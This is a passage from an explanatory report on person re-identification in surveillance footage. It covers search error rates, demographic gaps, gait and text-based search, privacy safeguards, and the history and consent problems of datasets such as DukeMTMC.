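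Suppose that the system wrongly reports a stranger as a match in one of every 10,000 comparisons and finds 80% of the true sightings. An investigator searches 1,000,000 tracks for a person in a red jacket. That is roughly what 500 cameras record in four hours if 500 people pass each camera every hour. The person appears in 20 of the tracks. The system finds 16 of these and also reports about 100 strangers, so about 14% of its roughly 116 results are right.

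The investigator then searches only the ten cameras nearest the station, for the hour after 3.10 pm. This leaves 5,000 tracks, five of which show the person. With the same software, cut-off and error rates as before, the system finds four of the five and returns an average of 0.5 false matches, so almost 90% of the results are right.

In general, if a search covers N tracks of other people and T tracks of the right person, with a false-match rate f and a share r of true sightings found, then

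share of results that are right = rT / (rT + fN)

The city-wide search covers 200 times as many tracks as the local one but contains only four times as many true sightings. For 90% of its results to be right while it still finds 16 sightings, its false-match rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 560,000.

This favours a local investigation that starts from a confirmed sighting and works outwards. The investigator finds the person at the bus stop at 3.22, then searches the cameras a few minutes further along, and so on, which keeps each search small. However, the investigator sees only part of the person's day. The local search in the example could never find the other 15 sightings, and if the person left by taxi, the trail may end at the kerb. A citywide search for everywhere the person went returns mostly strangers, so an investigator should treat its results as leads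 to check.

If the person is not in the footage, the city-wide search returns about 100 candidates, all of them wrong. The local search still has roughly a 39% chance of returning at least one wrong candidate, assuming false matches occur independently. An investigator who is sure the suspect passed one of the ten cameras may well accept that candidate.

False matches are probably not independent, however, because people who look alike often gather in the same place. If the ten cameras surround a football ground after a match, the system might wrongly report one stranger in 500 instead of one in 10,000. The local search would then return ten wrong candidates along with the four right ones. Narrowing the time and place removes most strangers, but it may leave those dressed like the suspect.

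Fauzan and colleagues used time and place to adjust similarity scores instead of excluding tracks. On Market-1501, travel times and the rule about the query's camera together raised the mAP of a strong model by 5.6 points, from 86.2%. Shuffling the time stamps used to learn the travel times removed about 3.4 of those points, so that much of the gain came from real information about when people walk where. The adjustment corrected the top result for 4.2% of queries and made it wrong for 0.1%. Most of the gain came from queries whose true matches were in the same stretch of video. The gain is modest, but a city-wide search would probably benefit more, because a gallery from one supermarket contains few people who can be ruled out by distance.

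### Sex, skin tone and dress

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The clearest published evidence of this in re-ID concerns women in modest dress. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues trained CLIP-ReID on their Iranian and Iraqi footage, then searched separately for men and women. The top result was the right person in 68.3% of searches for men and 45.6% of searches for women. A second model, SOLIDER, had a similar gap, at 59.8% for men and 35.0% for women.

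Retraining on equal numbers of men and women hardly changed the gap for CLIP-ReID: 69.6% for men and 44.7% for women. The researchers did this to test whether the gap came from having too few women in the dataset, which has 1,338 men and only 509 women.

Clothing and visibility explain more of the difference between women and men. Long, loose, dark garments hide the shape of the body and leave fewer details to compare. The women in the queries were also hidden from the camera much more often. A separate program tried to locate 18 body points, such as elbows and knees, on each person. By that measure, 42% of the women were mostly hidden, compared with fewer than 4% of the men. Among people in clear view, matching was still less accurate for women than for men. Among slightly hidden people it was more accurate for women, but there were only 21 women in that group. The experiment cannot separate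 the effect of being a woman from the effect of wearing a hijab or chador. Women in similar dress in Britain or China may face the same errors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

There also appears to be no published test of re-ID errors by skin tone. This is a serious gap because police already buy the technology, and research on related technologies fills it only partly. For face matching, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that one system's false-match rate on real faces was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces, the worst-affected ethnic group, as for White faces, the least affected. The same system's rate was 2.5 times as high for women as for men. For seven openly available systems, the ratio between the most and least affected ethnic groups was about three on photographs. These figures should not be applied to a re-ID search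 for a red jacket, because that search matches clothing rather than faces, and street cameras often record no usable face.

Still, body-matching networks make some use of faces. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) studied four networks built to recognise people over long periods. The face contributed to accuracy even though nobody had trained the networks specifically on faces, and the networks' embeddings contained information about the person's gender. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues, by contrast, lost very little accuracy when they blurred the faces in their surveillance footage. A bias in face matching could therefore affect re-ID where the pictures are sharp, but would matter less on an ordinary street camera. The gender information suggests that a system will tend to confuse women with other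 women and men with other men, but it does not show which group has more errors.

Bias could also enter at the detection stage. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of driving footage. On average, the detectors missed men and women at similar rates, and likewise people with dark and light skin. But they missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and footage, mainly because children look smaller in the picture. Street cameras film from above rather than through a windscreen, so the result may not hold for them. If it does, a search for a missing child is more likely than a search for an adult to fail before matching begins.

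People who dress alike are hard for anybody to tell apart. Xu (2020), in *Black Re-ID*, points out that most systems rely on colour and texture, and that black clothes or dim light leave little of either. Xu's program gives more weight to the head and shoulders when the person is in black. *See What You Seek* (2024) reports failures among people in very similar colours and mentions uniforms and dark winter coats as common cases. There seem to be no published error rates for a school gate, a building site or a march where everyone wears black. These would be more useful to a police force than a slightly better score on the Market-1501 benchmark.

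### How much a human reviewer corrects

People are not very good at checking matches for someone they do not know, but suppliers and police forces often answer worries about false matches by saying that a person checks the results.

In *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, Mileva and Burton (2019) asked 50 students to look for strangers in real recordings from a busy British railway station. Each student watched 14 two-minute clips, each alongside either one or three photographs of the target from documents such as passports and driving licences. The target appeared in half of the clips, but the students did not know the proportion. They could pause and rewind freely, and finished by clicking on the person or answering that the target was not there.

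When the target was absent and the students had one photograph, they were right 57% of the time and picked out a stranger the other 43%. Across all the trials that the researchers recorded on screen, about 59% of the students' choices were correct. The students did worst, with 52% of choices correct, when they watched the whole clip first and then returned to possible suspects, which is close to how an operator works through a list of candidates.

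Three photographs of the target, taken on different occasions, raised accuracy by around ten percentage points. In a second study, with 24 people, 16 photographs gave about the same benefit. In a third, with 40 people, high-definition footage was better than standard definition. Moving pictures of the target's head made no difference, and neither did a story explaining why the person was wanted or missing, tested on a further 24 people. Combining independent judgements by majority vote also raised accuracy, but it took 19 people with one photograph to be as accurate as one person with three. With standard-definition footage, groups larger than three brought no further improvement, probably because the footage lacked the details needed to decide.

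The participants were nearly all students, but police officers also did very poorly in an earlier experiment described by Mileva and Burton, which involved matching people in short CCTV clips to good photographs. Students who knew the people in the clips were almost always right. Knowing the person seems to matter more than being a police officer, and an investigator searching for an unknown suspect does not have that advantage.

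The station experiment tested faces in raw footage, while a re-ID operator compares whole bodies in a list that software has already ranked. The operator's task could be easier, because a red jacket is visible at a distance and the list is short, or harder, because everyone on the list looks similar. Mileva and Burton did not test either effect, so their error rates cannot be applied directly to re-ID.

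A rough calculation still shows that reviewed matches are much more reliable after a local search than after a city-wide one. Suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of the right candidates and wrongly accepts 20% of the strangers. After the city-wide search, about 13 right candidates and 20 strangers remain, so only 39% of the accepted results are right. After the local search, 30 right candidates remain for every stranger, so about 97% are right. Even the city-wide figure is probably too high, because the calculation applies the same 20% error rate to strangers whom the software confused with the suspect as to any others. A stranger with the same jacket, build and rucksack as the suspect is likely to fool both the software and the reviewer.

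## Searching by gait, written description or general-purpose image search

If the person in the red jacket returns to the station the next morning in a grey coat, the software has to match features that don't change with clothes. *CMCC-ReID* (2026) lists those that researchers have tried, including body joints, outlines, gait and three-dimensional body shape. Other researchers use ordinary colour images but train the network to give less weight to clothes.

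### Separating the body from the clothes

One method trains two networks against each other. The first produces embeddings, and the second predicts from each embedding what the person is wearing. Training adjusts the first network so that the second one's predictions fail, which gradually removes information about clothes from the embeddings. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) places DIFFER, a leading model for re-identifying people who have changed clothes, among methods that separate identity from clothes, hairstyle and accessories in this or similar ways.

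Another method uses geometry to remove the part of an embedding that depends on clothes. Suppose that an embedding has three numbers, and that the first depends only on clothes and the other two only on the body. The person in the red jacket has the embedding (4, 1, 2) on Monday and (0, 1, 2) on Tuesday in the grey coat. A stranger in a red jacket has (4, 2, −1). The Monday embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the stranger's and 0.49 with the Tuesday embedding, so the stranger ranks higher. If the system deletes the first number, the similarities become 0 for the stranger and 1 for the right person.

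In real embeddings, information about clothes is spread over many numbers, and the system has to learn which combinations to remove. *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that learns these combinations separately for each picture, using clothing descriptions written by the language model GPT-4o. Clothes also obscure the body's shape in the picture. A padded coat makes a thin person look broad, and training cannot recover the shape of a waist hidden under it.

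Nir and colleagues instead change which pictures the network trains on. Each batch contains people who look alike, and the program tends to choose pictures of each person from two cameras, in very different outfits. The network has to place a picture of a man in a red jacket close to one of the same man in a grey coat, and far from one of another man of similar build. On PRCC, a standard test with changed clothes, choosing both people and outfits this way gave a Rank-1 accuracy of 73.6%, against 67.1% when the program chose them at random. Always taking the most extreme examples made the result 3.7 points worse, much as Hermans and colleagues had found with the hardest triplets.

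When people had changed clothes, the final version of the system ranked the right person first in 74.5% of searches on PRCC, which is about as good as any published method. When they kept the same clothes, it was right in every search. CLIP-ReID ranks the right person first in 95% of searches on Market-1501, but in only 17.5% on PRCC after a change of clothes, because it had not been trained for that task. Training for changes of clothes therefore helps a great deal, but about a quarter of searches still put the wrong person first.

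PRCC is also an easy test in some ways. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) reports that it contains 221 people, each in two outfits, filmed by three cameras. On LTCC, where 152 people wear up to 14 outfits each, the same system had a Rank-1 accuracy of 60.2% and an mAP of only 34.4%. An investigator would often find one sighting of the person in other clothes and miss most of the rest. When the gallery also included pictures of people in their original clothes, Rank-1 accuracy rose to 93.8%, so a benchmark that mixes same-clothes and changed-clothes pictures can make a system look much better at handling new clothes than it is.

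Nir and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so these scores all come from cameras the models had seen in training. The training also needs labelled pictures of each person in at least two outfits. Researchers can ask volunteers to change clothes, but a police force would have to identify the same people on different days before it could label its own street footage. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) says that methods for recognising people who have changed clothes often depend on sharp pictures from a limited range of angles, and may fail when the person is blurred or far away.

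### How gait recognition works

Gait recognition compares videos of people walking. A program cuts the walker out of each frame, leaving a white silhouette on a black background, often only 64 pixels square. A network turns the sequence of silhouettes into an embedding, and the search proceeds as before. The silhouettes don't show colour or pattern, so a red jacket and a grey one of the same cut look identical.

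Besides silhouettes, gait recognition can use the output of a pose program, which reduces each frame to 17 points, such as the shoulders, knees and ankles, or fits a standard three-dimensional body model with 6,890 points on its surface. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines both with silhouettes. Its system draws the joints and limbs inside the silhouette, merges three successive frames to capture movement, and processes the body model in a second branch of the network. The table gives the Rank-1 accuracy for different inputs, with training and test footage from the same dataset.

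| Input | SUSTech1K (outdoors) | CCPG (varied clothing) | Gait3D (supermarket) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints only | 47.3% | 60.5% | 22.4% |
| Silhouettes only | 77.4% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Silhouettes with joints drawn in | 81.3% | 85.9% | 81.1% |
| The same, plus a 3D body model | 85.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Joint positions show a person's movement and limb lengths, but almost nothing of their outline. Systems that use only joint positions are far less accurate than those that use silhouettes. Part of the gap may come from errors in locating knees and elbows on small, blurred figures. Even so, the results suggest that "gait" systems recognise people largely by their outline, which includes hair, bags and the cut of a coat.

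This would explain why gait searches are still less accurate after a change of clothes. On SUSTech1K, which has 1,050 people filmed outdoors, a strong silhouette method called DeepGaitV2 was right in 83.5% of searches for people walking normally. The figure fell to 46.3% after a change of clothes and 27.3% at night. DPGait, which uses points on the body's surface as well as the joints, was right in 90.3% of searches for people walking normally, 64.3% after a change of clothes and 63.1% at night.

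The largest test in public places is GREW, with 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras. Its test set has 6,000 people, each with two gallery sequences and two queries, according to *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026). The best Rank-1 accuracy in the comparison by Lin and colleagues is 85.8%, for a method that uses silhouettes and joints. That is impressive for a search among 6,000 people without colour. The best figure on Gait3D is almost the same, 85.6%. The Gait3D footage comes from 39 cameras in a supermarket, according to *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026), although Lin and colleagues list it as an outdoor dataset.

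As with clothing, accuracy falls sharply on new cameras. Lin and colleagues' system was right in 47.3% of searches on SUSTech1K after training on Gait3D, and in 26.3% on Gait3D after training on SUSTech1K. On CCPG, a set of 200 people in different outfits, the system trained on Gait3D's supermarket footage found 83.8% of the people when the difference was a bag, but only 15.0% when they had changed their clothes. DPGait scored 88.6% on the changed-clothes test after training on CCPG, and 7.9% after training on SUSTech1K. Gait would give an investigator little help in finding the person in the grey coat if the system had not been trained on footage from the cameras being searched.

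Companies were selling gait recognition to the police well before these results. In October 2018 the Beijing company Watrix launched a search product that it said could recognise a suspect from 50 metres away. Global Times' *Beijing firm unveils gait recognition tech* (2018) predicted that local security departments would adopt it. A few weeks later, AP's *Chinese 'gait recognition' tech IDs people by how they walk* reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using such software. The following year, however, Watrix's chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, spoke only of trials in those two cities and Chongqing, in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*.

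Huang said the product's database included wanted people whose gait was already on record, so the product could identify a stranger as well as link sightings. He also claimed an accuracy of over 96% in the laboratory. GaitSet, a leading academic method from about the same time, also did well on indoor tests but scored 46.3% on GREW. The laboratory figure is therefore weak evidence of how the product performed on a street.

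Later documents show continued official interest in gait search in China, but they don't show that police use it routinely. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation issued a draft standard, *Gait retrieval technical requirements for public video and image*, for consultation. In *Gait recognition algorithm based on 3D-CNN and integrated Transformer* (2025), Li, Dai and Yan report research done at the country's criminal police university with money from the Ministry of Public Security. Shen, Zhao and colleagues, who review uses in aviation security in *Deep learning-based gait recognition methods and its applications in civil aviation security* (2026), still describe the technology as having potential.

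### Searching with a written description

Sometimes the investigator has no picture of the person and wants to search the footage using a witness's description, such as "a man in a green coat with a white rucksack".

Older systems handled this with fixed labels. Separate programs estimated each person's sex, the colour of their coat and whether they carried a bag, and the investigator filtered the results. Galiyawala and Raval (2021), in *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query*, call such traits soft biometrics. They stress that a description narrows the search but does not identify anyone, because several people can fit it. If one passer-by in a thousand wears a green coat and carries a white rucksack, even a perfect search of the 80,000 tracks from the forty cameras would return about 80.

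Fixed labels also limit the questions. If the developers did not include rucksacks, the investigator cannot search for one. Image-text models such as CLIP removed most of this limit. One network turns pictures into embeddings and another turns sentences into embeddings of the same length. Training brings each picture close to its own description and moves it away from the descriptions of other pictures. For a picture v and its description t, the loss is

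L = −log [ exp(v · t / τ) / Σ exp(v · tⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum covers all the descriptions in the batch and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.6 with its own description and 0.5 and 0.2 with two others, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.72 and the loss 0.33. If training changes the similarities to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from descriptions to pictures.

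Once the system is trained, the investigator can search the gallery with any sentence, even one that mentions a slogan on a placard or a kind of religious dress that no developer had planned for. The system will handle unusual descriptions less reliably, however. *Vision-Grounded Semantic Learning and Alignment for Scalable Multilingual Text-Based Person Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with this kind of general training have largely replaced earlier ones, and that researchers are now extending the search to languages other than English. *Cross-modal Fuzzy Alignment Network for Text-Aerial Person Retrieval and A Large-scale Benchmark* (2026) applies text search to aerial images.

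The usual benchmark for searching by written description, CUHK-PEDES, has a test set of 3,074 pictures of 1,000 people, according to *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (2026). In June 2026 *ROGLE* (2026) reported a Rank-1 accuracy of 76.9% on it, and 67.0% and 65.2% on two other datasets. These scores are high for this kind of search. Earlier systems listed in the paper scored between about 52% and 63% on the two other datasets.

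However, the benchmark descriptions are much better than anything a witness is likely to supply. Ji, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STaG*, point out that such descriptions exist only because annotators looked at pictures of the person and described what they saw. A witness has to remember details that an annotator can see, such as the white soles of the shoes and the strap over the left shoulder, and may get the colour of the coat wrong. There seem to be no published results for descriptions written from memory, which would be the obvious test for police use.

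Text search also loses accuracy with new cameras. Ji and colleagues call the loss catastrophic, and paying people to describe thousands of passers-by at each site would cost too much, so they have a multimodal language model write the descriptions. But such models write in a rigid style, and a network trained only on their sentences does worse with sentences written by people. Ji and colleagues therefore take older pictures that already have human descriptions, add machine-written ones, and train the network to match both to the same picture. The network should then learn to disregard the style and be able to use the machine-written descriptions from the new site.

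### An object search that also finds people

A police force might decide that searching for people is too intrusive and buy a system that searches only for objects, such as a particular car or bag. The developer could try to prevent the system from matching people by training it on footage without any people, but Nguyen and colleagues found that such a system could still match them.

The researchers made two training sets of about 93,000 pictures each from a collection of ordinary video clips with labelled objects in 40 categories, including about 2,000 people. The first set contained 3,308 objects, of which 1,792 were people, and the second contained 3,304 objects and no people. They trained several networks on each set to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same object, then used pictures of people as queries. They supplied exact outlines of every object so that the networks could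 not rely on the background.

Among the networks trained on data without people, EVA-02 did best, with an mAP of 87.2% on people in the video clips. It reached 89.7% when the training set included people. Leaving people out lowered the other networks' mAP by only 1.3 to 3.4 points.

The 87.2% figure should be read with care because pictures of a person in an ordinary video clip usually share the same clothes, lighting and camera. On the standard re-ID benchmarks CUHK03 and Market-1501, the networks trained without images of people reached at most 34.6% and 25.8% respectively. A purpose-built system such as FM-ReID reaches 92.3% on Market-1501. An investigator using this kind of general object search on street footage would get a poor re-ID system, but it would still find some people, which the buyer would have had no reason to expect.

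Earlier exposure to people improves the networks' matching but is not necessary for it. All but one of the networks had already trained on very large general collections of pictures, which presumably include many people. CLIP scored 68.3% on the people in the clips before Nguyen and colleagues trained it further. A CLIP network they trained from scratch on the set without people reached 78.4% on the clips and 17.7% on Market-1501.

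Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov introduced the term "overlearning" in 2020 for cases like this, in which a network acquires abilities beyond the task it was trained for. The network can probably tell people apart because it learned to distinguish cars or dogs by colour, texture, pattern and shape, which also distinguish a person in a red jacket from one in a green coat. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the CUHK03 pictures to the upper clothing, the mAP of a model trained without images of people fell only from 33.8% to 25.6%.

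### Two safeguards

The simpler safeguard leaves people out of the index. A detection program labels every object in the footage, and the system discards the embedding of anything labelled "person", so no search can return it. With CLIP, this cut the mAP for people in the clips from 86.8% to 4.4%, and the mAP for other objects only from 89.9% to 89.0%.

Removing people from the index depends on the detector labelling them correctly, so anyone it mistakes for another kind of object stays in. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these mistakes may be more common for some groups, which would leave them less protected, and that nobody has measured this on realistic surveillance footage. The system's operator can also put people back in the index.

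The second safeguard changes the network. Ordinary training moves pictures of the same person together, and Nguyen and colleagues add a "confusion loss" that scatters them:

L = (1/γ) log(1 + Σ exp(γ(s − m)))

Here s is the similarity between two pictures of people, m is the highest similarity the designer will tolerate, and γ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. The sum covers only pairs with a similarity above m. With invented settings of m = 0.3 and γ = 10, a single pair with a similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.5. Training then lowers the pair's similarity, and the pair drops out of the sum once that is below 0.3. If training succeeds, the system scores two pictures of the person in the red jacket as no more alike than pictures of two strangers.

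On its own, the confusion loss left mAP at 10.6% for people and reduced it to 82.8% for objects. It also needs training pictures of people, which the developer had hoped to avoid.

Together, the two safeguards reduced the mAP for people to 1.7% and the mAP for objects from 89.9% to 82.0%. The system therefore kept about 91% of its object-search performance, not 82% as the paper's summary states. The drop was larger on a second set of clips, in which objects often block one another, where the score for objects fell from 63.5% to 51.5%.

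The protection is incomplete, because Nguyen and colleagues found that a determined user can partly restore the ability to match people. Even if people are hard to find on average, some individuals may not be. The safeguards would do more to prevent casual misuse than to stop an operator who wants to search for people. A buyer should therefore test an object-search product on pictures of people, whatever data it was trained on. The buyer should not assume that the law on biometric data will cover what the test finds, since Nguyen and colleagues doubt that European law does.

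### Matching people from above without colour

Other researchers want to match people using images that reveal less about them. A depth camera records the distance to each point instead of its colour. Mounted on the ceiling, it produces something like a relief map of a person's head and shoulders, without showing their face or the colour of their clothes. A transport operator could use such cameras to measure how people move through a station.

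In *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization*, Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2025) used short depth sequences to match people entering an area with people leaving it. On TVPR2, a dataset of 1,027 people, the nearest match was right for 88.4% of the people in the test. Adding colour raised this to 99.5%.

Matching everyone at once improved the depth result to 94.6%. Suppose Ann's entry sequence is at distance 1 from exit sequence X and 2 from Y, while Ben's is at distance 1.1 from X and 5 from Y. Taken separately, both are closest to X. If each exit sequence can belong to only one person, the best overall solution matches Ann to Y and Ben to X, for a total distance of 3.1, compared with 6 for the opposite pairing. This works only if everyone who comes in also goes out past the camera, which would not hold in a station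 with several exits.

The method also transfers poorly. Without retraining, the nearest match was right in 47.8% of cases on another overhead dataset and 25.0% on one filmed from the front. Even on TVPR2, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 86% as the number of people grew.

In 2026 the same researchers organised a contest called TVRID, using images of 86 people who walked under four cameras and over a stepladder. When both the query and the searched images were depth images, the best entry had a Rank-1 accuracy of 98.9% and the median entry 30.6% (Delécluse and colleagues, 2026). The final test used only some of the 86 people. The depth images clearly held enough information to tell nearly all of those people apart, but most teams could not extract it.

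In another part of the contest, which matters more for privacy, entries had to use a colour picture of a person to find the same person among the depth images. The median entry was right in 8.8% of searches, but the best was right in 99.8%. Someone with a colour picture of a known person could therefore use such a system to find that person in supposedly anonymous depth footage. The organisers conclude that depth is "privacy-enhancing, but not automatically privacy-guaranteeing". Their colour pictures came from the same overhead cameras as the depth images, so the result does not show that the search would work with a picture from an ordinary street camera, which films people from the side.

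With depth images, an employee who looks through the recordings will not recognise a neighbour, and a thief who copies them gets no faces to run through facial recognition. The operator can still follow one person from camera to camera, though, and a single identification along the way, such as from a registered travel card at a ticket barrier, would link that person's name to the whole route.

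## Where the methods and the training footage came from

The networks that match people across cameras were trained on footage of airport passengers, shoppers and students who happened to walk past. The six datasets in the table appear throughout the field's papers. The figures for i-LIDS, GRID, iLIDS-VID and Market-1501 come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Released | People | Cameras | Place |
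|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-LIDS | 2009 | 119 | 2 | Airport arrivals hall |
| GRID | 2009 | 250 | 8 | London Underground station |
| iLIDS-VID | 2014 | 300 | 2 | Airport arrivals hall |
| Market-1501 | 2015 | 1,501 | 6 | Outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| DukeMTMC | 2016 | about 2,000 | 8 | Duke University, North Carolina |
| MSMT17 | 2018 | 4,101 | 15 | University campus |

The Home Office compiled i-LIDS, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, to test video surveillance software. Researchers cut 476 pictures of 119 people from its airport footage, about four of each person. The later iLIDS-VID has two short video tracks of each person instead of single pictures. GRID, from Queen Mary University of London, has 1,275 pictures. It shows 250 people twice each, and the other 775 pictures show people who have no match.

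These early datasets were too small for neural networks. Most had only two pictures of each person, which give one matching pair for training, whereas fifteen pictures give 105. When Zheng and colleagues wrote their survey in 2016, neural networks had overtaken hand-designed methods on Market-1501 but still trailed them on VIPeR, a 2007 dataset of 632 people with two pictures each.

Market-1501 also made the test more realistic by using a detector to draw the rectangles around people and including some of the detector's mistakes, such as patches of background, in the gallery. Even so, the survey called for much larger datasets. Two years later, researchers at Peking University released MSMT17, with almost three times as many people.

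It is much harder to establish whether these people agreed to take part. The survey's tables of datasets list the year, the numbers of people, pictures and cameras, the source of the rectangles and the scoring method, but not consent. Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher who traces where such footage goes, says in Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations* that the makers of CCTV datasets rarely sought consent, and that when they did, they still included people who had not given it. Harvey was speaking generally, so his remark does not show whether people at the airport, the Underground station or the two Chinese universities consented.

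### What went wrong at Duke

The consent arrangements for DukeMTMC are public because the university investigated them. On one day in March 2014, eight cameras on the Duke campus each recorded 85 minutes of video. The researchers chose a time when students would be walking between classes, according to *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), an article in The Chronicle, the university's student newspaper. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study, whose stated purpose was to help researchers compare methods of tracking many people across many cameras.

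The number of people in the Duke MTMC dataset is uncertain. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, found that the original paper gave a figure of 2,700, but the accompanying file had labels for only 1,812 people. The researchers usually gave the number as 2,000.

Carlo Tomasi, the Duke professor who took responsibility for the project, wrote in a letter to The Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), that posters at every entrance to the area explained the research and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody asked. The lack of requests does not show that people consented, because they were included unless they opted out. Students could easily have missed the posters, and those who read them could hardly have guessed that foreign companies and military academies would use the footage.

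Duke's Institutional Review Board, the committee that approves research on people, had agreed to filming in a "defined indoor space", with the data given only to people who requested it. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the footage on a public website. The board investigated after press reports about the dataset, and the website closed on 25 April 2019. Duke gave the departure from the approved plan, not the use of the footage in China, as its reason for withdrawing the dataset.

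The university's spokesman, Michael Schoenfeld, argued in The Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) that outdoor parts of the campus are public spaces, where anyone may appear in an Instagram post or a security recording. The university did not concede that filming there was unlawful. Unlike a typical Instagram post, DukeMTMC came with labels that linked each passer-by's appearances across eight cameras, so anyone who downloaded it could follow individual students across the campus. The footage included students entering the university chapel.

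Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in identifying people. He apologised to everyone in the recordings. But other researchers were free to use the footage differently. According to Harvey, pictures of the Duke students ended up in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising low-resolution faces. SeeQuestor, which supplies software to police forces, partly funded the dataset.

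### How long the Duke footage stayed in use

Chinese institutions used DukeMTMC more than institutions in any other country. Harvey and his colleague Jules LaPlace, whose count the Chronicle cites, attributed 143 verified citations, or 47.8% of the total, to China and 57 to the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and the companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk, all four of which have supplied facial recognition to the police. Harvey also lists work by Microsoft, IBM and Vision Semantics, a company that has worked with the British Ministry of Defence. These papers show who tested methods on footage of the Duke students, but not which methods later went into a product.

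The footage stayed in use after the website closed. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) could no longer find the original footage, but two datasets derived from it were still available. Most researchers had already been using derived datasets, especially DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of images cropped from the video for testing re-ID.

Peng and colleagues examined a 20% sample of the papers that cited DukeMTMC or its derivatives and found 73 uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal. If the sample is representative, there were about 365 uses that year. While that research was under way, they reported in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* that they had counted at least 135 papers published after the takedown. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues were still using the Duke footage in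 2024 to test CLIP-ReID.

Researchers probably kept using the dataset partly because they need to test a new method on the same pictures as the old ones to tell whether it is better. Another reason, according to Peng and colleagues, is that the creators never clearly told other researchers to stop. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, and the dataset's web address simply stopped working.

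The licence also offered little protection. It prohibited commercial use, but a government can use footage for surveillance without any commercial purpose, and it is unclear whether the ban covers a network trained on the footage. The drawback of deleting every copy is that nobody could then examine the pictures used to train existing systems.

### How much research is about surveillance

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how much of computer vision research concerns watching people. One program picked out the computer vision papers from a collection of more than 100 million publications. Another used each paper's title and abstract to identify the problem it addressed.

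The researchers then selected six tasks with surveillance uses: re-ID, face recognition, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. They listed about forty terms for these tasks and counted any paper whose extracted tasks included one of those terms.

About 14,000 of the roughly 260,000 computer vision papers published in English between 2015 and 2019, or 5.5%, dealt with at least one of the six tasks. Re-ID grew fastest, from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, when it made up about 16% of surveillance papers but less than 1% of all computer vision papers. The re-ID count is probably somewhat too high, because the search terms included "person detection", which driverless cars also need.

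Researchers at Chinese institutions produced 56% of the re-ID papers over the five years, and almost two-thirds in 2019. A paper with authors in two countries counted as half a paper for each. China's share of all surveillance papers was smaller, rising from 36% to 42%. Surveillance tasks made up about 6% of Chinese computer vision research, close to the world average.

Acharya and colleagues give no British share for re-ID alone. Across the six tasks, British institutions contributed to 751 papers, or 483 when credit is split between countries. That is about 3.5% of the world total, compared with about 40% for China. The Chinese figure is probably too low because the study covers only papers in English. The study also omits secret research and unpublished company work from every country.

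Some of the progress in re-ID also came from general research on training neural networks, which none of these counts include, so a university that refused all re-ID projects could still help improve re-ID systems. *Bag of Tricks and a Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-Identification*, the most cited re-ID paper of 2019, reported high accuracy on Market-1501. Acharya and colleagues take this result as evidence that the field's gains owed more to general improvements in training neural networks than to methods designed for re-ID.

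### From research papers to patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) used a different counting method and found a far larger share. They collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential conference, and linked them to more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

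A team of six read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. They judged that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Most of these dealt with bodies or body parts, and most of the others with places such as homes, offices and streets. Only one paper and one patent dealt exclusively with something non-human. The remaining papers and patents used general words such as "images" or "objects" without saying whether these included people.

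For the full collection, the researchers counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any word or phrase from a list of nearly 60, and more than 11,000 patents did. Among papers cited in at least one patent, surveillance patents cited 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s. Between the two decades, the number of papers cited in patents also rose from 664 to 2,327, so the number cited in surveillance patents increased more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840.

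Nature published a version of the study in 2025. The publisher's summary, reproduced in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, repeats the 90% and 86% figures and the fivefold increase. It also reports that far more of the papers cited in surveillance patents came from the United States and China than from other countries. The United Kingdom came third, according to Trinity College Dublin, which employs Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers.

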